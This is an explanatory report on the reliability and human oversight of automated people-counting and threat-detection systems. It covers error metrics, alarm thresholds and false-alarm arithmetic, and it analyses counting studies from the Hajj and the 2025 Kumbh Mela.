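# Reliability and human oversight of automated counting and detection in security screening

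## How counting and detection systems work and how their errors are measured

Police forces, event organisers, airports and schools use software to count people and find objects in images. Counting software estimates how many people are in a camera's view and, in some versions, how close together they stand. Detection software looks for one kind of thing, such as a gun in a video frame, an unattended bag, or explosives in an X-ray of a suitcase. A person, called the operator, usually watches, checks or acts on the software's output. Airports call their operators screeners.

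Most current counting and detection systems use neural networks, which are programs with a very large number of adjustable values. A training procedure adjusts these values until the program's output comes close to the right answers, which people have marked on a set of images. The program then processes unmarked images and makes mistakes on some of them. Whether an operator can notice a mistake depends a good deal on the form of the output.

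### Boxes, masks, points and density maps

The most direct way to count people is to find each of them. A detector draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each body it finds, and the number of boxes is the count. *Object Counting Across Modalities* (Owusu and Sheshappanavar, 2026), a survey of counting research since 2013, describes such counts as highly auditable because an operator can look at the box on the screen for each unit in the total. The weakness is occlusion, which occurs when one person blocks the view of another. A detector needs most of a body to be visible, so it misses many people in a tight crowd.

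Segmentation software marks the exact pixels that belong to each person, called a mask, and counts the masks. A shoulder and half a head may be enough for a mask where a box would fail. *HAJJv2-CrowdCount* (AlYabis, AlTuwaim and colleagues, 2026), which compares counting methods on video of the pilgrimage to Mecca, describes the typical fault, in which the software merges neighbours in similar clothes into a single mask and counts them as one person.

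Point-based software instead places a dot on each head, which is often the only part of a person visible from a high camera above a packed crowd. Dots also suit the available training data, because people who label crowd pictures usually mark each head with a dot, as drawing hundreds of boxes takes too long. A method that needs boxes must then estimate their size from the dots. *Rethinking Counting and Localization in Crowds* (2021), which proposed a method based on points alone, calls this estimation error-prone and sometimes infeasible.

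A density map gives up on finding individuals. Developers take the labelled dots and smear each one into a small blur whose pixel values add up to exactly 1. The network learns to produce a map of such blurs from the picture alone, and the count is the sum of all the values in the map:

count = D(1) + D(2) + … + D(n), where D(i) is the value at pixel i.

Three people who overlap might produce one smudge with values that add up to 2.9. The software adds 2.9 to the total without deciding where one person ends and the next begins, which is why the method copes with crowds in which boxes fail. *A Survey on Deep Learning-based Single Image Crowd Counting* (2020) rates density maps high for the accuracy of the total and medium for the location of people, with poorer accuracy in sparse scenes. It rates boxes low for the total and high for location. A blur that fits a head close to the camera is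 too large for one farther away, and Owusu and Sheshappanavar list the resulting over- and under-counts as a standing limitation of maps with a fixed blur. The operator sees a coloured map and a total, with no individual people marked to check the count against.

Software that counts visitors over time in video has to follow each person from frame to frame, because someone who leaves the picture and returns should be counted only once. Counting the people in view at one moment does not require this tracking.

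A total count also doesn't show how densely people are packed. *Composition Loss for Counting, Density Map Estimation and Localization in Dense Crowds* (2018) points out that the number of people in an image can be safe overall while one region is dangerously crowded. To assess the risk of a crush, an organiser needs the density at the most crowded spot, in people per square metre. Calculating this requires the ground area covered by each part of the image as well as the number of people in it.

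All four methods suffer from domain shift, a difference between the images a system learned from and those it meets in use. Chen, Xia and Wang (2026), in *Granular Ball Guided Stable Latent Domain Discovery for Domain-General Crowd Counting*, list changes in crowd density, viewpoint, scene layout, lighting and background clutter as common causes, and warn that accuracy can fall drastically. Labelling images from every new site would help, but it takes a lot of work. Accuracy measured on one set of cameras is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on another.

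### Measuring the error of a count

The error of counting software is measured against a count made by hand, which depends on a rule about whom to include. AlYabis and colleagues had their annotators leave out people who were heavily hidden or too distant to make out. Their comparison therefore measures error against the number of clearly visible people, which in a dense crowd can be well below the number present.

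For each image, the error is the software's count minus the hand count. Two averages summarise the errors over a set of images. The mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, regardless of sign. The bias is the average of the signed errors, so it shows whether the software tends to over-count or under-count.

mean absolute error = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / n

bias = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

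If a system overcounts by 50 people in one image and undercounts by 50 in another, its bias is zero because the errors cancel, but its mean absolute error is 50. Such a system is adequate for a city that wants the average attendance over an afternoon, but not for a steward who must decide immediately whether to close a gate, because each reading is off by 50. If the system overcounted by 50 in both images, the bias and the mean absolute error would both be 50, and subtracting 50 from each reading would correct the counts for as long as the pattern held.

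Many studies also report the root mean squared error, which is calculated by squaring the errors, averaging them and taking the square root. It gives large errors more weight than the mean absolute error does. Four errors of 50 people give 50 on both measures. Errors of 10, 10, 10 and 170 also have a mean absolute error of 50, but their root mean squared error is about 85. A gap between the two figures suggests that some readings were far off.

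Some authors, including AlYabis and colleagues, express bias relative to the size of the crowd rather than in people, which can reverse its sign. Suppose software counts 150 people where there are 100, and 900 where there are 1,000. In people, the errors are +50 and −100, and the bias is their average, −25, an under-count. In relative terms, the errors are +50% and −10%, and the bias is +20%, an over-count. Both figures are correct, so a reader comparing two systems needs to know which measure each developer used.

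Errors can also cancel within a single image. In an example from Owusu and Sheshappanavar, a picture contains ten apples and three tomatoes. The software finds seven apples, misses three that are partly hidden, and mistakes the three tomatoes for apples. It reports ten apples, so its measured error is zero. In a picture of a crowd, textures mistaken for heads can similarly offset people the software missed. Boxes, masks or points would let an operator discover these errors because they show where in the image the software counted each object. A total count or the mean absolute error would not reveal them.

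### From a score to an alarm

For each suspicious region in an image, a detector computes a score, often between 0 and 1, that is higher the more the region resembles the target. A score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90% chance that the region contains the target. Someone sets a threshold, and the software raises an alarm for any region that scores above it.

Suppose an X-ray system examines fifteen bags, five of which hold a knife. The bags with knives score 0.92, 0.81, 0.66, 0.38 and 0.27. Of the ten harmless bags, one holds an umbrella and scores 0.58, two others score 0.41 and 0.30, and the other seven score below 0.20. With the threshold at 0.60, the system finds three of the five knives and raises no false alarms. At 0.35 it finds four knives and stops two harmless bags. At 0.25 it finds all five and stops three harmless bags. No threshold finds all five knives without a false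 alarm, because the umbrella scores higher than two of the knives. Only a detector with less overlap between the scores of knives and harmless items could avoid this trade-off.

Counts based on boxes or masks also depend on the threshold, since only regions that score above it are counted. Changing it can therefore change the number on the operator's screen even when the crowd stays the same. AlYabis and colleagues lowered the threshold for one detector from the usual 0.25 to 0.10 after finding on a trial video that the higher value excluded many real people in dense scenes.

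Each decision about a bag has one of four outcomes: a hit (an alarm for a bag with a target), a miss (no alarm for a bag with a target), a false alarm (an alarm for a harmless bag) or a correct rejection (no alarm for a harmless bag). The hit rate is the share of bags with targets that set off an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless bags that do. Neither rate is meaningful alone because, as Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) note in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, a screener who called every bag suspicious would have a hit rate of 100% and a false alarm rate of 100%.

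Their remark concerns people, and the theory behind it, signal detection theory, covers people and machines alike. It treats every decision as a comparison of some quantity of evidence with a threshold. Psychologists use it to separate the ability to tell targets from harmless things, which they call sensitivity, from the readiness to raise an alarm. The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

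d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a percentage into a distance along the bell curve. A screener with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5% has a d′ of about 2.9. So does a colleague with 95% and 10%. By this measure the two are equally able, and the second is merely quicker to call a bag suspicious.

In baggage screening, d′ can change even when screeners' skill does not. Sterchi and colleagues had 31 certified screeners judge bags in their normal way and also with instructions to call bags suspicious more readily. Their d′ fell under the second set of instructions. A variant called d_a, which allows the evidence to vary more among bags with prohibited items than among harmless ones, held steady, and Sterchi and colleagues recommend calculating it alongside d′. A modest difference in d′ between two groups of screeners may therefore reflect a difference in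 caution rather than skill.

Setting the threshold means choosing an acceptable balance between missed threats and false alarms, which CREATE (2022), a research centre at the University of Southern California, calls "an inherently subjective value judgment" in aviation security. The National Research Council, an advisory body to the US government, reports that the Transportation Security Administration puts detection first in baggage screening and has to deal with many false alarms as a result. By contrast, *Automated Detection of Firearms and Knives in a CCTV Image* describes a system designed to keep false alarms as few as possible, even if it misses some weapons, because an operator who gets too many alarms starts to ignore them. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* supports this concern. It describes how low thresholds, the norm where safety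 is at stake, produce mostly false alarms, after which people respond more slowly and less often.

### Why most alarms are false when targets are rare

An operator who faces an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be real. This probability is the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, which some reports call precision. It depends on prevalence, which is how often a real target occurs among everything screened, so it can't be calculated from the hit rate and false alarm rate alone.

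If a machine with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5% screens 1,000,000 bags, of which 100 hold a target, it catches 90 of the targets. It also stops 5% of the 999,900 harmless bags, or 49,995.

| | Bag holds a target | Bag is harmless | All bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 49,995 | 50,085 |
| No alarm | 10 | 949,905 | 949,915 |
| All bags | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Of 50,085 alarms, 90 are correct. The positive predictive value is about 0.18%, or roughly one alarm in 560. In general form:

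positive predictive value = (hit rate × prevalence) / (hit rate × prevalence + false alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

Raising the hit rate would hardly help, because nearly all the false alarms come from the large number of harmless bags. If the machine caught all 100 targets, only 0.20% of its alarms would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct, it could stop only about one harmless bag in 11,000. The share of correct alarms depends just as much on prevalence. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2015), a paper for managers of US defence and homeland security programmes, describes an invented cargo scanner with the same hit rate and false alarm rate. About 1% of the items it scans hold a threat, and 15% of its alarms are correct. Its operator would find a real threat in about one of every seven alarms, compared with one in 560 for the bag-screening machine.

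Overall accuracy, which sales material often cites, doesn't show any of this. The machine in the table classifies about 95% of bags correctly, but one that never raised an alarm would classify about 99.99% correctly even though it would detect nothing.

Screening can still be worthwhile when most of its alarms are false. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* compares it to fire alarms, which are mostly false but impose a small burden relative to the lives they save. The comparison holds only where checking an alarm takes few resources. One way to reduce the resources needed is to pass the alarms to a second check. Cazares adds a more precise machine after her hypothetical scanner. The scanner flags 590 items, 90 of them real threats, and after the second machine 113 alarms remain, of which 88 are real. The positive predictive value rises from 15% to 78%. The hit rate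 of the whole chain falls from 90% to 88% because the second machine misses two of the threats the scanner flagged, and it cannot recover the ten that the scanner missed.

Bags arrive one at a time, so screeners can count the harmless ones that caused no alarm. Continuous video of a street or corridor has no such units, so there is no natural way to count how often the software correctly raised no alarm. Cazares therefore recommends reporting false alarms per hour, per area or per distance for such systems. Developers can still calculate a percentage by treating each frame as an item, but this makes the system look better than it is. A camera that takes 25 frames a second produces 90,000 an hour, so a false alarm rate of 0.1% per frame could mean up to 90 false alarms in that hour, or fewer if the software merges alarms from neighbouring frames. Cazares also warns that official documents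 use "false alarm rate" for several of these quantities without distinguishing between them.

### What the operator sees

In one arrangement, the operator views every image and the software marks regions that may contain a threat. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, describe the common form at airports, a red rectangle around the possible target. The operator can correct the software by dismissing a false alarm or by spotting a weapon in an image without a rectangle. Whether this happens depends on compliance, which is acting on an alarm, and reliance, which is treating the absence of an alarm as a sign of safety. Chavaillaz and colleagues measure compliance as the proportion of alarms that the operator confirms, and reliance as the proportion of images without an alarm that the operator accepts as safe.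 If both were 100%, the operator would reproduce every error the software made. A rectangle may also draw the operator's attention away from a second object that the software left unmarked.

Other operators resolve alarms. They examine a bag, visitor or video clip that the software has flagged, often using means that the software lacks, such as opening the bag. They can correct false alarms, but they can also create a miss by clearing a real alarm.

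In a narrower role, officers see only the images that the software has flagged, a mode called image on alarm only when used for cabin baggage. Checked bags on US airlines have long gone through a similar process, which the National Research Council's *Quantifying the Risk of False Alarms with Airport Screening of Checked Baggage* describes. A scanner takes cross-sectional images of the bag, and an algorithm searches them. If it finds nothing, the bag goes to the aircraft and no officer sees the image. If it finds something, an officer looks at the image on a screen and may clear the bag. Bags that the officer does not clear go to an inspection room, where other officers examine the suspect item or test it for traces of explosive. Anything still unexplained goes to a bomb disposal team. Bags with regions that the X-rays cannot penetrate go straight to the inspection room, as do bags that the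 conveyor system has lost track of. People therefore examine a bag or its image only after an alarm, a shielded region or a tracking fault. The National Research Council's *Detection of Explosives for Commercial Aviation Security* (1993) had already argued that automation could reduce the human role but not remove it, because clearing alarms takes judgement. That is a reason for people to review alarms, but not for them to check images in which the software finds nothing.

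An auditor reviews stored images and decisions after screening. This is too late to stop a bag, but it can show that a threshold is wrong or that one type of object is repeatedly missed. *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* describes a review in which an experienced screener compared 33,819 inspection images with the earlier verdicts of human inspectors and a detection program, and sorted them by who had been right. The results table has rows for images that only the humans wrongly cleared and images that only the program wrongly cleared, but no row for images that both wrongly cleared. There may have been no such images, but the reviewer also judged from the images and would have missed any object that no one could recognise in them.

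### Why misses are harder to measure than false alarms

An airport can count its false alarms because staff open the flagged bag and can record that it held something harmless, such as a hairdryer. Misses are harder to count because, as Cazares notes, nobody examines the items that don't trigger an alarm. A miss is discovered only if the target does harm or someone finds it another way.

Opening a sample of the cleared bags is a poor way to measure missed targets because they are so rare. In the example of the million bags, 949,915 bags cause no alarm and ten of them hold a target. Staff would have to open about 95,000 cleared bags to expect to find one. A steady record of samples with no targets would be about as consistent with a hit rate of 50% as with one of 90%.

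Measuring missed detections requires planted targets. Developers use them in laboratory tests, and inspectors test checkpoints with concealed objects. Airports also use threat image projection, in which software inserts stored images of prohibited items into X-rays of real baggage and records whether the screener reacts. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* states that screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback because they rarely encounter real threats.

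Tests with planted targets measure the hit rate for those targets. Whether that rate carries over to a weapon that an attacker has chosen and hidden depends on how well the testers anticipated the attacker's choices. Test series also tend to be short, and a system that misses one target in ten has about a 4% chance of completing 30 trials without a miss. The proportion of items that hold a threat is also artificial in a test. Cazares recommends putting threats in half the test items, then calculating the positive predictive value for the prevalence expected in service. This is sound for a machine with a fixed threshold but less sound for people, who are less likely to report a target when targets are rare.

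Outsiders also have limited access to performance data. *Can laptops be left inside passenger bags if motion imaging is used* reports only relative differences in screeners' performance and withholds the measured values as security-confidential. The National Research Council found only limited data of any kind on the detection of actual threats in checked baggage.

Counting errors are easier to check because a reviewer can recount the people in a recorded frame and find both over-counts and under-counts. However, people who are not visible in the frame are missing from both the original count and the recount.

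## Counting pilgrims at the Hajj

The Hajj is the yearly pilgrimage to Mecca, in Saudi Arabia. About two million people take part over four or five days, and they crowd into the same few places, such as the Mataf, the open floor where pilgrims circle the Kaaba in a rite called the Tawaf. *Tracking Individual Targets in High Density Crowd Scenes* (2014), an analysis of video from the 2009 pilgrimage, found up to 7 or 8 people per square metre there. At such densities people push to regain space, and the pushes travel through the crowd as waves. The analysis's statistical estimates of crowd size were 92% correct on average but only 84% on the most crowded images.

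Saudi authorities monitor the Hajj partly with AI crowd analysis, which they use to predict congestion and redirect pilgrims away from crowded routes, according to Abushamala (2026) in *Saudi Arabia deploys drones, AI to enhance security during 2026 Hajj pilgrimage*. Public tests of how well software counts Hajj crowds are rare. AlYabis and colleagues published one in July 2026 and describe earlier tests as private or lacking second-by-second counts.

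### Three programs on nine videos

The test used nine videos from HAJJv2, a collection of Hajj footage. The collection covers places including the Tawaf area, the plain of Arafat and the Jamarat, where pilgrims throw pebbles at pillars (*A Machine Learning Model for Crowd Density Classification in Hajj Video Frames*, 2025). AlYabis and colleagues took one frame per second, 167 in all, and had annotators count the people in each. They then ran three programs, none of them trained on Hajj images. YOLO-World draws a box around anything that matches a typed description, in this case a person, and counts the boxes. SAM3Count counts masks. APGCC counts points on heads, and its developers trained it on ShanghaiTech, a standard set of crowd photographs.

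AlYabis and colleagues reported one video separately because it showed about 1,700 people in every frame, and errors on it would have dominated the averages. On the other 148 frames, SAM3Count had the lowest mean absolute error, 70.4 people, followed by YOLO-World with 92.0 and APGCC with 152.9. SAM3Count found 54% of the people in the hand counts and YOLO-World found 28%. APGCC reported more than twice as many people as the annotators did.

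An organiser who read only these averages would choose SAM3Count. The errors at different crowd sizes favour a different program for crowded scenes:

| People in the frame | SAM3Count | YOLO-World | APGCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 16.4 | 30.3 | 135.8 |
| 100 to 300 | 62.1 | 100.2 | 184.3 |
| 300 to 1,000 | 308.1 | 304.8 | 114.9 |
| About 1,700 (one video) | 1,698.1 | 1,699.1 | 391.7 |

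APGCC is the least accurate of the three programs at lower densities but the most accurate above roughly 300 people per frame. In the video with 1,700 people, it still missed nearly a quarter of the crowd, while the other two found almost nobody. AlYabis and colleagues advise against trusting any of the three at that density.

Hajj footage exposes known weaknesses of counting people with boxes and masks. In a packed crowd filmed from a steep angle, YOLO-World has few whole bodies to box, and people far from the camera are too small for it to detect. SAM3Count works better on partly hidden people, which explains its lead in thinner crowds. But pilgrims wear the ihram, a plain white garment, so neighbouring pilgrims look almost identical and their masks merge. APGCC instead marks heads, which stay visible from above.

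APGCC's good result in dense crowds is also partly due to over-counting. It counts far too many people in thin crowds and too few at 1,700. Somewhere between these sizes the two errors cancel, so the total error is small whether or not the points are on real heads.

### A count that falls as the crowd grows

AlYabis and colleagues also calculated the correlation between each program's count and the hand count over the 148 frames. Correlation ranges from −1, when one quantity falls in a straight line as the other rises, to 1, when both rise together in a straight line. It was 0.52 for APGCC, −0.64 for YOLO-World and −0.89 for SAM3Count, so YOLO-World and SAM3Count tended to report fewer people in frames that contained more.

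Suppose a steward has orders to close a gate when a corridor holds 300 people, and relies on SAM3Count's figure. As the corridor fills, masks merge and the figure drops. The corridor then seems to be emptying, which gives the steward a reason to let more people in. Lowering the limit to 200 would add little safety, because the figure moves away from any upper limit as the danger grows.

The program can't detect this failure from its own output either. A rule that switched from SAM3Count to APGCC whenever SAM3Count counted more than 300 people would not switch in the dense crowds where APGCC is needed, because SAM3Count's counts there are low. Treating a low count as a sign of a dense crowd would also be unreliable, despite the strong correlation between the two. The emptiest frames that AlYabis and colleagues describe held about 56 people, and an empty corridor would produce a low count as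 well, so a count of two could mean two people or 1,700.

Picking the best of the three programs for every frame would have cut the error from 70.4 to 44.1. That requires knowing the true count in advance, so 44.1 is the lowest error that switching between them could achieve. Switching in practice would need a separate estimate of how dense the scene is. *A Machine Learning Model for Crowd Density Classification in Hajj Video Frames* describes a model that could provide one. It sorts HAJJv2 frames into moderate, overcrowded and very dense by their texture and edges, without trying to find individuals, and shows organisers a flashing red light for the densest class.

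The correlations may exaggerate the effect at a single camera because they combine eight videos with different viewpoints. If the fullest scenes were also filmed from the most difficult angles, the angles account for some of the fall. An operator watching the video would also see that a count of two is wrong for a packed courtyard. The danger is greatest when the count goes to a dashboard or an automatic gate rule without the video.

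### How much the test can support

The reversal in dense crowds is based on only about 18 seconds of video, sampled at one frame per second. This estimate comes from the published averages, because the overall errors of all three programs fit their errors by crowd size only if about 70 frames had fewer than 100 people, 60 had 100 to 300, and 18 had 300 to 1,000. Those 18 frames account for more than half of SAM3Count's total error.

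The test videos probably include few crowds near 1,000. A program cannot miss more people than are present, so SAM3Count's error of 308 means the frames held at least about 308 people on average. Its counts fell towards zero in the fullest videos, which suggests the true average was not much higher. The test is therefore weak evidence about crowds of 500 to 1,000. APGCC's error of 115 is smaller than the other programs' errors, but in a crowd of 320 it would still be more than a third of the people present, which is a poor basis for closing a gate.

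AlYabis and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 56.0 to 86.1 for SAM3Count's overall error and 78.0 to 107.2 for YOLO-World's. They calculated these intervals by repeatedly drawing random sets from the 148 frames. Frames taken a second apart show nearly the same people from the same angle, so the 148 frames carry much less information than 148 separate scenes would. The real uncertainty is therefore larger, and the ranking of the two programs could easily change with another eight videos.

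The hand counts include only clearly visible people, so the two programs that under-counted missed a greater share of the real crowd than the results show. Some of APGCC's surplus points may mark partly visible people whom the annotators left out. Checking those points against the images would show how many are heads. Partly hidden people seem unlikely to explain the whole surplus, because APGCC's average error was 136 in frames with fewer than 100 people.

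The same annotator counted each frame twice and looked again when the totals differed. This catches slips, but if the annotator habitually left out too many people, both counts would be too low by the same amount, and only a second annotator would reveal the error.

For three of the nine videos, annotators started from a detector's output and added the people it had missed. The procedure as described doesn't include deleting false detections, so some may have stayed in the hand count. Even a careful annotator may also end up closer to the detector's count than someone who starts from nothing. Both effects would favour YOLO-World, which is a detector, and any program that makes similar mistakes. None of these three videos is among the five most crowded, so the reversal doesn't depend on them, but SAM3Count's lead in thinner crowds partly does.

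The table groups frames by the number of people in view, not by people per square metre. The crossover at 300 therefore applies only to these cameras, and operators at another site would have to measure their own.

The software was not trained on Hajj images, so its errors show what an organiser would get by installing existing software without preparation, not how well software could count pilgrims after training on suitable images.

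### Errors by crowd size in other studies

Farazi, Ciftler and colleagues (2026), in *CrowdCue*, published in September 2026, trained a vision-language model to count people. Such a model takes an image and a question and answers in words. They used 5,010 crowd photographs for training and 1,332 others for testing, with these results:

| People in the image | Images | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
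| 0 to 50 | 171 | 9.0 |
| 50 to 200 | 498 | 16.2 |
| 200 to 500 | 378 | 52.9 |
| 500 to 1,000 | 160 | 144.2 |
| More than 1,000 | 125 | 448.6 |

The error again rises steeply with crowd size, and the model consistently under-counts crowds above 1,000 people. Images of these crowds make up 9% of the test but contribute over half of the total error, so the overall average error of 81.6 isn't typical of either small or large crowds. The error of 53 for crowds of 200 to 500 is far below the roughly 300 that SAM3Count and YOLO-World reached in the fuller Hajj frames. This is probably partly because Farazi and colleagues trained their model on photographs of crowds of all sizes, including very large ones. The photographs also differ from Hajj video in viewpoint and labelling, so comparing the errors doesn't isolate the effect of training.

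Point-based software may be more accurate in dense crowds, but it can also report a large crowd where there is none. P2PNet, a program that marks heads with points as APGCC does, was tested on 35 images with no people. It correctly reported zero for three of them and counted 2,334 people in the worst case. The vision-language model correctly reported zero for 33.

*Validated Adaptation for Aerial Crowd Monitoring at Mass Gathering Scale* (AllGhayth, AlOtaibi and AlSubaie, August 2026) tested density-map software on drone video. All three researchers work at the same Riyadh firm as AlYabis and colleagues, and AlOtaibi took part in both studies, so the second does not independently confirm the first. In unfamiliar scenes with more than 291 people, the software had a mean absolute error of 194.7 and a bias of −194.7, which is possible only if it under-counted virtually every time. It also under-counted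 virtually every time in scenes of 129 to 291 people, where it missed 170 on average, and in smaller scenes, where it missed 70.

The researchers then let the software adapt itself without any labelled images. A neural network of this type rescales its internal values using averages stored during training, and the simplest form of adaptation replaces these with averages from the new video. Adaptation reduced the error from 194.7 to 98.5 in the fullest scenes, leaving about half the under-count, and from 70.3 to 9.4 in the emptiest. These results need some caution because the study's figures are not very consistent. It reports an error of 14.6 on familiar video and an increase of 48 on new scenes, but the errors in the three groups of scenes average about 145.

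### Warning signs that miss the damage

If unfamiliar video causes errors, software could measure how unfamiliar the video is and warn the operator when that measure is high. AllGhayth and colleagues tried this with a score based on the difference between the stored averages and the new ones. They scored the same drone scenes clean and with four kinds of artificial damage, and set the warning threshold at 0.0022, twice the score for clean video.

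| Video | Shift score | Error without adaptation | Error with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.00110 | 36.9 | 34.6 |
| Heavily compressed | 0.00135 | 87.5 | 44.3 |
| Motion blur | 0.00207 | 93.4 | 42.2 |
| Noise | 0.00655 | 102.3 | 67.1 |
| Low light | 0.04279 | 81.2 | 46.4 |

Compression more than doubled the error but barely changed the score, and the score for blur also stayed below the threshold. Low light produced by far the highest score but the smallest increase in error of the four. AllGhayth and colleagues conclude from this that the size of a domain shift does not predict the loss of accuracy. They report a rank correlation of 0.20 between the two, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

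That general conclusion rests on five conditions, too few to distinguish a moderate relationship from none (p = 0.75). The correlation of 0.20 is between the score and the percentage of the error that adaptation removed. The correlation between the score and the error before adaptation is 0.40, which is also inconclusive. The evidence is stronger for the narrower finding that two common kinds of damage more than doubled the error without triggering the warning, so an operator can't take the absence of a warning as evidence that the count is accurate.

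Because adaptation reduced the average error in all five conditions, AllGhayth and colleagues recommend leaving it on permanently and monitoring the worst results. But on clean video, one of five runs of the simplest method ended with an error of 65, compared with a typical value of about 35. Another risk is that software that adapts during an event changes after its last audit, so a check made in the morning may not hold later that day.

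The researchers also checked the counts for contradictions. People don't appear or vanish between two frames, so a change in an area's count should match the number who walked in or out. Adding this rule to the adaptation made almost no difference to the error. If the software misses half the people in both frames, the counts and the apparent movement both halve, so they still agree even though the count is wrong by half.

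Their early-warning system for congestion measures the flow of people into an area. Two of the six test clips contained dangerous episodes. The system missed one. In the other, it gave warning an average of 4.4 seconds ahead, and 23% of its alarms were correct. Two episodes are too few to estimate a hit rate, and a few seconds would leave a steward little time to act.

### Training on images from the site

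Training on the site's own images is the most direct way to address domain shift, but suitable Hajj images are scarce. *Pix2Pix-Hybrid* (2026) describes a set of 10,000 images with each head marked, but calls its labels inconsistent. *CrowdH-Edit* (2026) notes that some Hajj collections restrict access or cover only a few locations, such as the Tawaf, and that others record crowd behaviour or density classes without marking heads. Both projects generate artificial Hajj images to fill the gap. There is little basis yet for comparing a Hajj-trained counter with the three programs in the July test.

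Benchmark photographs give some idea of how much local training could help. *Towards Conditional Feature Alignment for Cross-Domain Counting* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the two parts of the ShanghaiTech set. Part A shows dense gatherings, with an average of 501 people per image, and Part B shows streets, with an average of 123. Software trained on Part A had an error of 31.6 on the street scenes, and training with labels from those scenes cut it by about four-fifths, to 5.8. Software trained on Part B had an error of 169.4 on the dense gatherings, and training with local labels cut it by only about half, to 86.8.

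An error of 87 on crowds averaging 501 is still about 17%. Better software can reduce the error on the same images, and Farazi and colleagues put the lowest recent error on Part A at about 48. We can only guess whether these percentages apply to the Hajj, because neither part of ShanghaiTech shows white-robed crowds from near-vertical cameras.

When no labelled local images are available, the choice of other training images still matters. In comparisons by Chen and colleagues, programs trained only on the street scenes had errors of 98 to 165 on the dense gatherings, while those trained on UCF-QNRF, a varied web collection with crowds of up to about 12,900, had errors of 64 to 74. An organiser can ask a supplier which crowds the software was trained on, and should be wary if most were sparse.

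### Auditing a counter

An organiser can check an automated counter by recounting people in stored frames, provided the sample includes the densest conditions. A random sample from a whole day would be mostly quieter scenes and could make SAM3Count look reliable. The auditor should instead draw a fixed number of frames from each density range.

The software's own counts cannot be used to sort the frames, because those SAM3Count miscounts most badly would end up in the group labelled "nearly empty". Turnstile records, a separate density classifier or a quick human judgement of each scene would be safer. Dividing the number of people by the ground area in view would also make the groups comparable across cameras.

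The frames should come from different days, hours and cameras so that they don't repeat the same scene. If errors within a group typically vary by about 100 people, 25 unrelated frames are enough to estimate the group's average error to within about 40 people. Twenty-five frames from consecutive seconds on one camera would give a far less certain estimate.

People also take shortcuts when they count crowds. *A Study of Human Gaze Behavior During Visual Crowd Counting* tracked the eyes of ten people as they counted the crowds in 30 pictures. With large crowds, they tended to count one section and extrapolate to the rest. A recount made this way is also an estimate, and a poor one when the crowd is uneven. Dividing the frame into small cells and marking every head avoids the problem. Two people should do this independently, without seeing the software's figure. They should record partly hidden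 people as a separate category so that the auditor can calculate the error with and without them.

Recounting takes too long to protect a crowd in real time. A second counter can run continuously and alert an operator when the two counts differ, but this works only if the counters fail in different ways. With 1,700 people present, SAM3Count and YOLO-World gave nearly identical counts close to zero. APGCC counted about 1,300 on average, so comparing it with either of them would have exposed the failure. Because APGCC over-counts thin crowds, the alert would have to respond only to unusually large gaps, or it would sound most of the day. The operator would then check the video, since a gap alone doesn't show which counter is wrong.

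The second counter must not receive the first one's result. Farazi and colleagues gave their vision-language model P2PNet's count as a printed number alongside the photograph, which reduced its average error to 62.7. When they multiplied the number by ten, the error rose to 939. In a version that received the number as text, the model's answers followed it most closely in the densest scenes, where an independent count would be most useful. Separate counts can still be combined afterwards. Averaging P2PNet's count with that of the model without the number gave an error of 74.1, compared with 84.5 and 81.6 for the two alone.

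The audit should report the bias for each range of density as well as the mean absolute error, because a model can overcount sparse crowds and undercount dense ones. Over the 148 less crowded frames, APGCC reported about twice the number of people present. An operator who learned this on quiet days might sensibly halve every reading. At the height of the pilgrimage, with 1,700 people in view and a reading of about 1,300, the same correction would give about 650.

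## Live crowd monitoring at the Kumbh Mela and in Seoul

At a live event, counting software sends its results to a control room. An operator there decides whether a reading calls for action, and police or stewards carry out any orders. Indian police built such a system for the 2025 Kumbh Mela, and Seoul has run a permanent one since 2023.

### Cameras and attendance totals at the Maha Kumbh

The Maha Kumbh Mela is a Hindu festival that takes place every 12 years in Prayagraj, in northern India, where pilgrims bathe at the meeting point of the Ganges and Yamuna rivers. In 2025 it ran from 13 January to 26 February on a temporary site of about 4,000 hectares.

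Officials gave very different figures for the number of AI cameras. In January Amit Kumar, the police officer in charge of the control centre, said there were more than 3,000 cameras across the site and the city, 1,800 of them AI-enabled, according to ThePrint's *No more ‘guesstimates’*. A month later, The Tribune's *AI-based surveillance to boost safety of pilgrims at Maha Kumbh* (2025) cited officials who put the number at about 250 out of 2,750. The German broadcaster DW reported more than 300, while the Indian government's Press Information Bureau described all 2,750 as AI-based. Kumar's figure includes the city, which may explain part of the gap. The software also reported fires, breached barricades and full car parks, so not every AI camera necessarily counted people, and the number that did remains uncertain.

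The best-known accuracy figure is a government forecast issued before the festival, not a measurement. Business Today's *Blending technology and devotion* (2024) reported that the government expected the headcount to reach "up to 95 percent accuracy", which makes 95 percent the maximum. The figure could refer to the people visible in one image or to the attendance for a whole day, which are very different claims.

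In Gulf News' *India uses AI to stop stampedes at Kumbh Mela*, Kumar explained that his team calculated attendance totals by measuring the flow and density of people at various entrances, adding up the results and interpolating from there. The site had 17 entry points. ThePrint reports that officials compared the numbers with information from the railways and road transport. According to Firstpost's *64 crore devotees and counting* (2025), the official total had passed 640 million by the last day, or about 14 million a day.

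Adding up flows at entrances counts entries, not different people. A pilgrim who enters on three days adds three to the total unless the software recognises returning visitors, and Kumar's description includes no such step. Interpolation adds further error, depending on how similar the unmeasured places and hours were to the measured ones. Even a total within 5% of the true number of entries could be wrong by about 32 million. Transport records are a useful independent check, but they miss people who arrive on foot.

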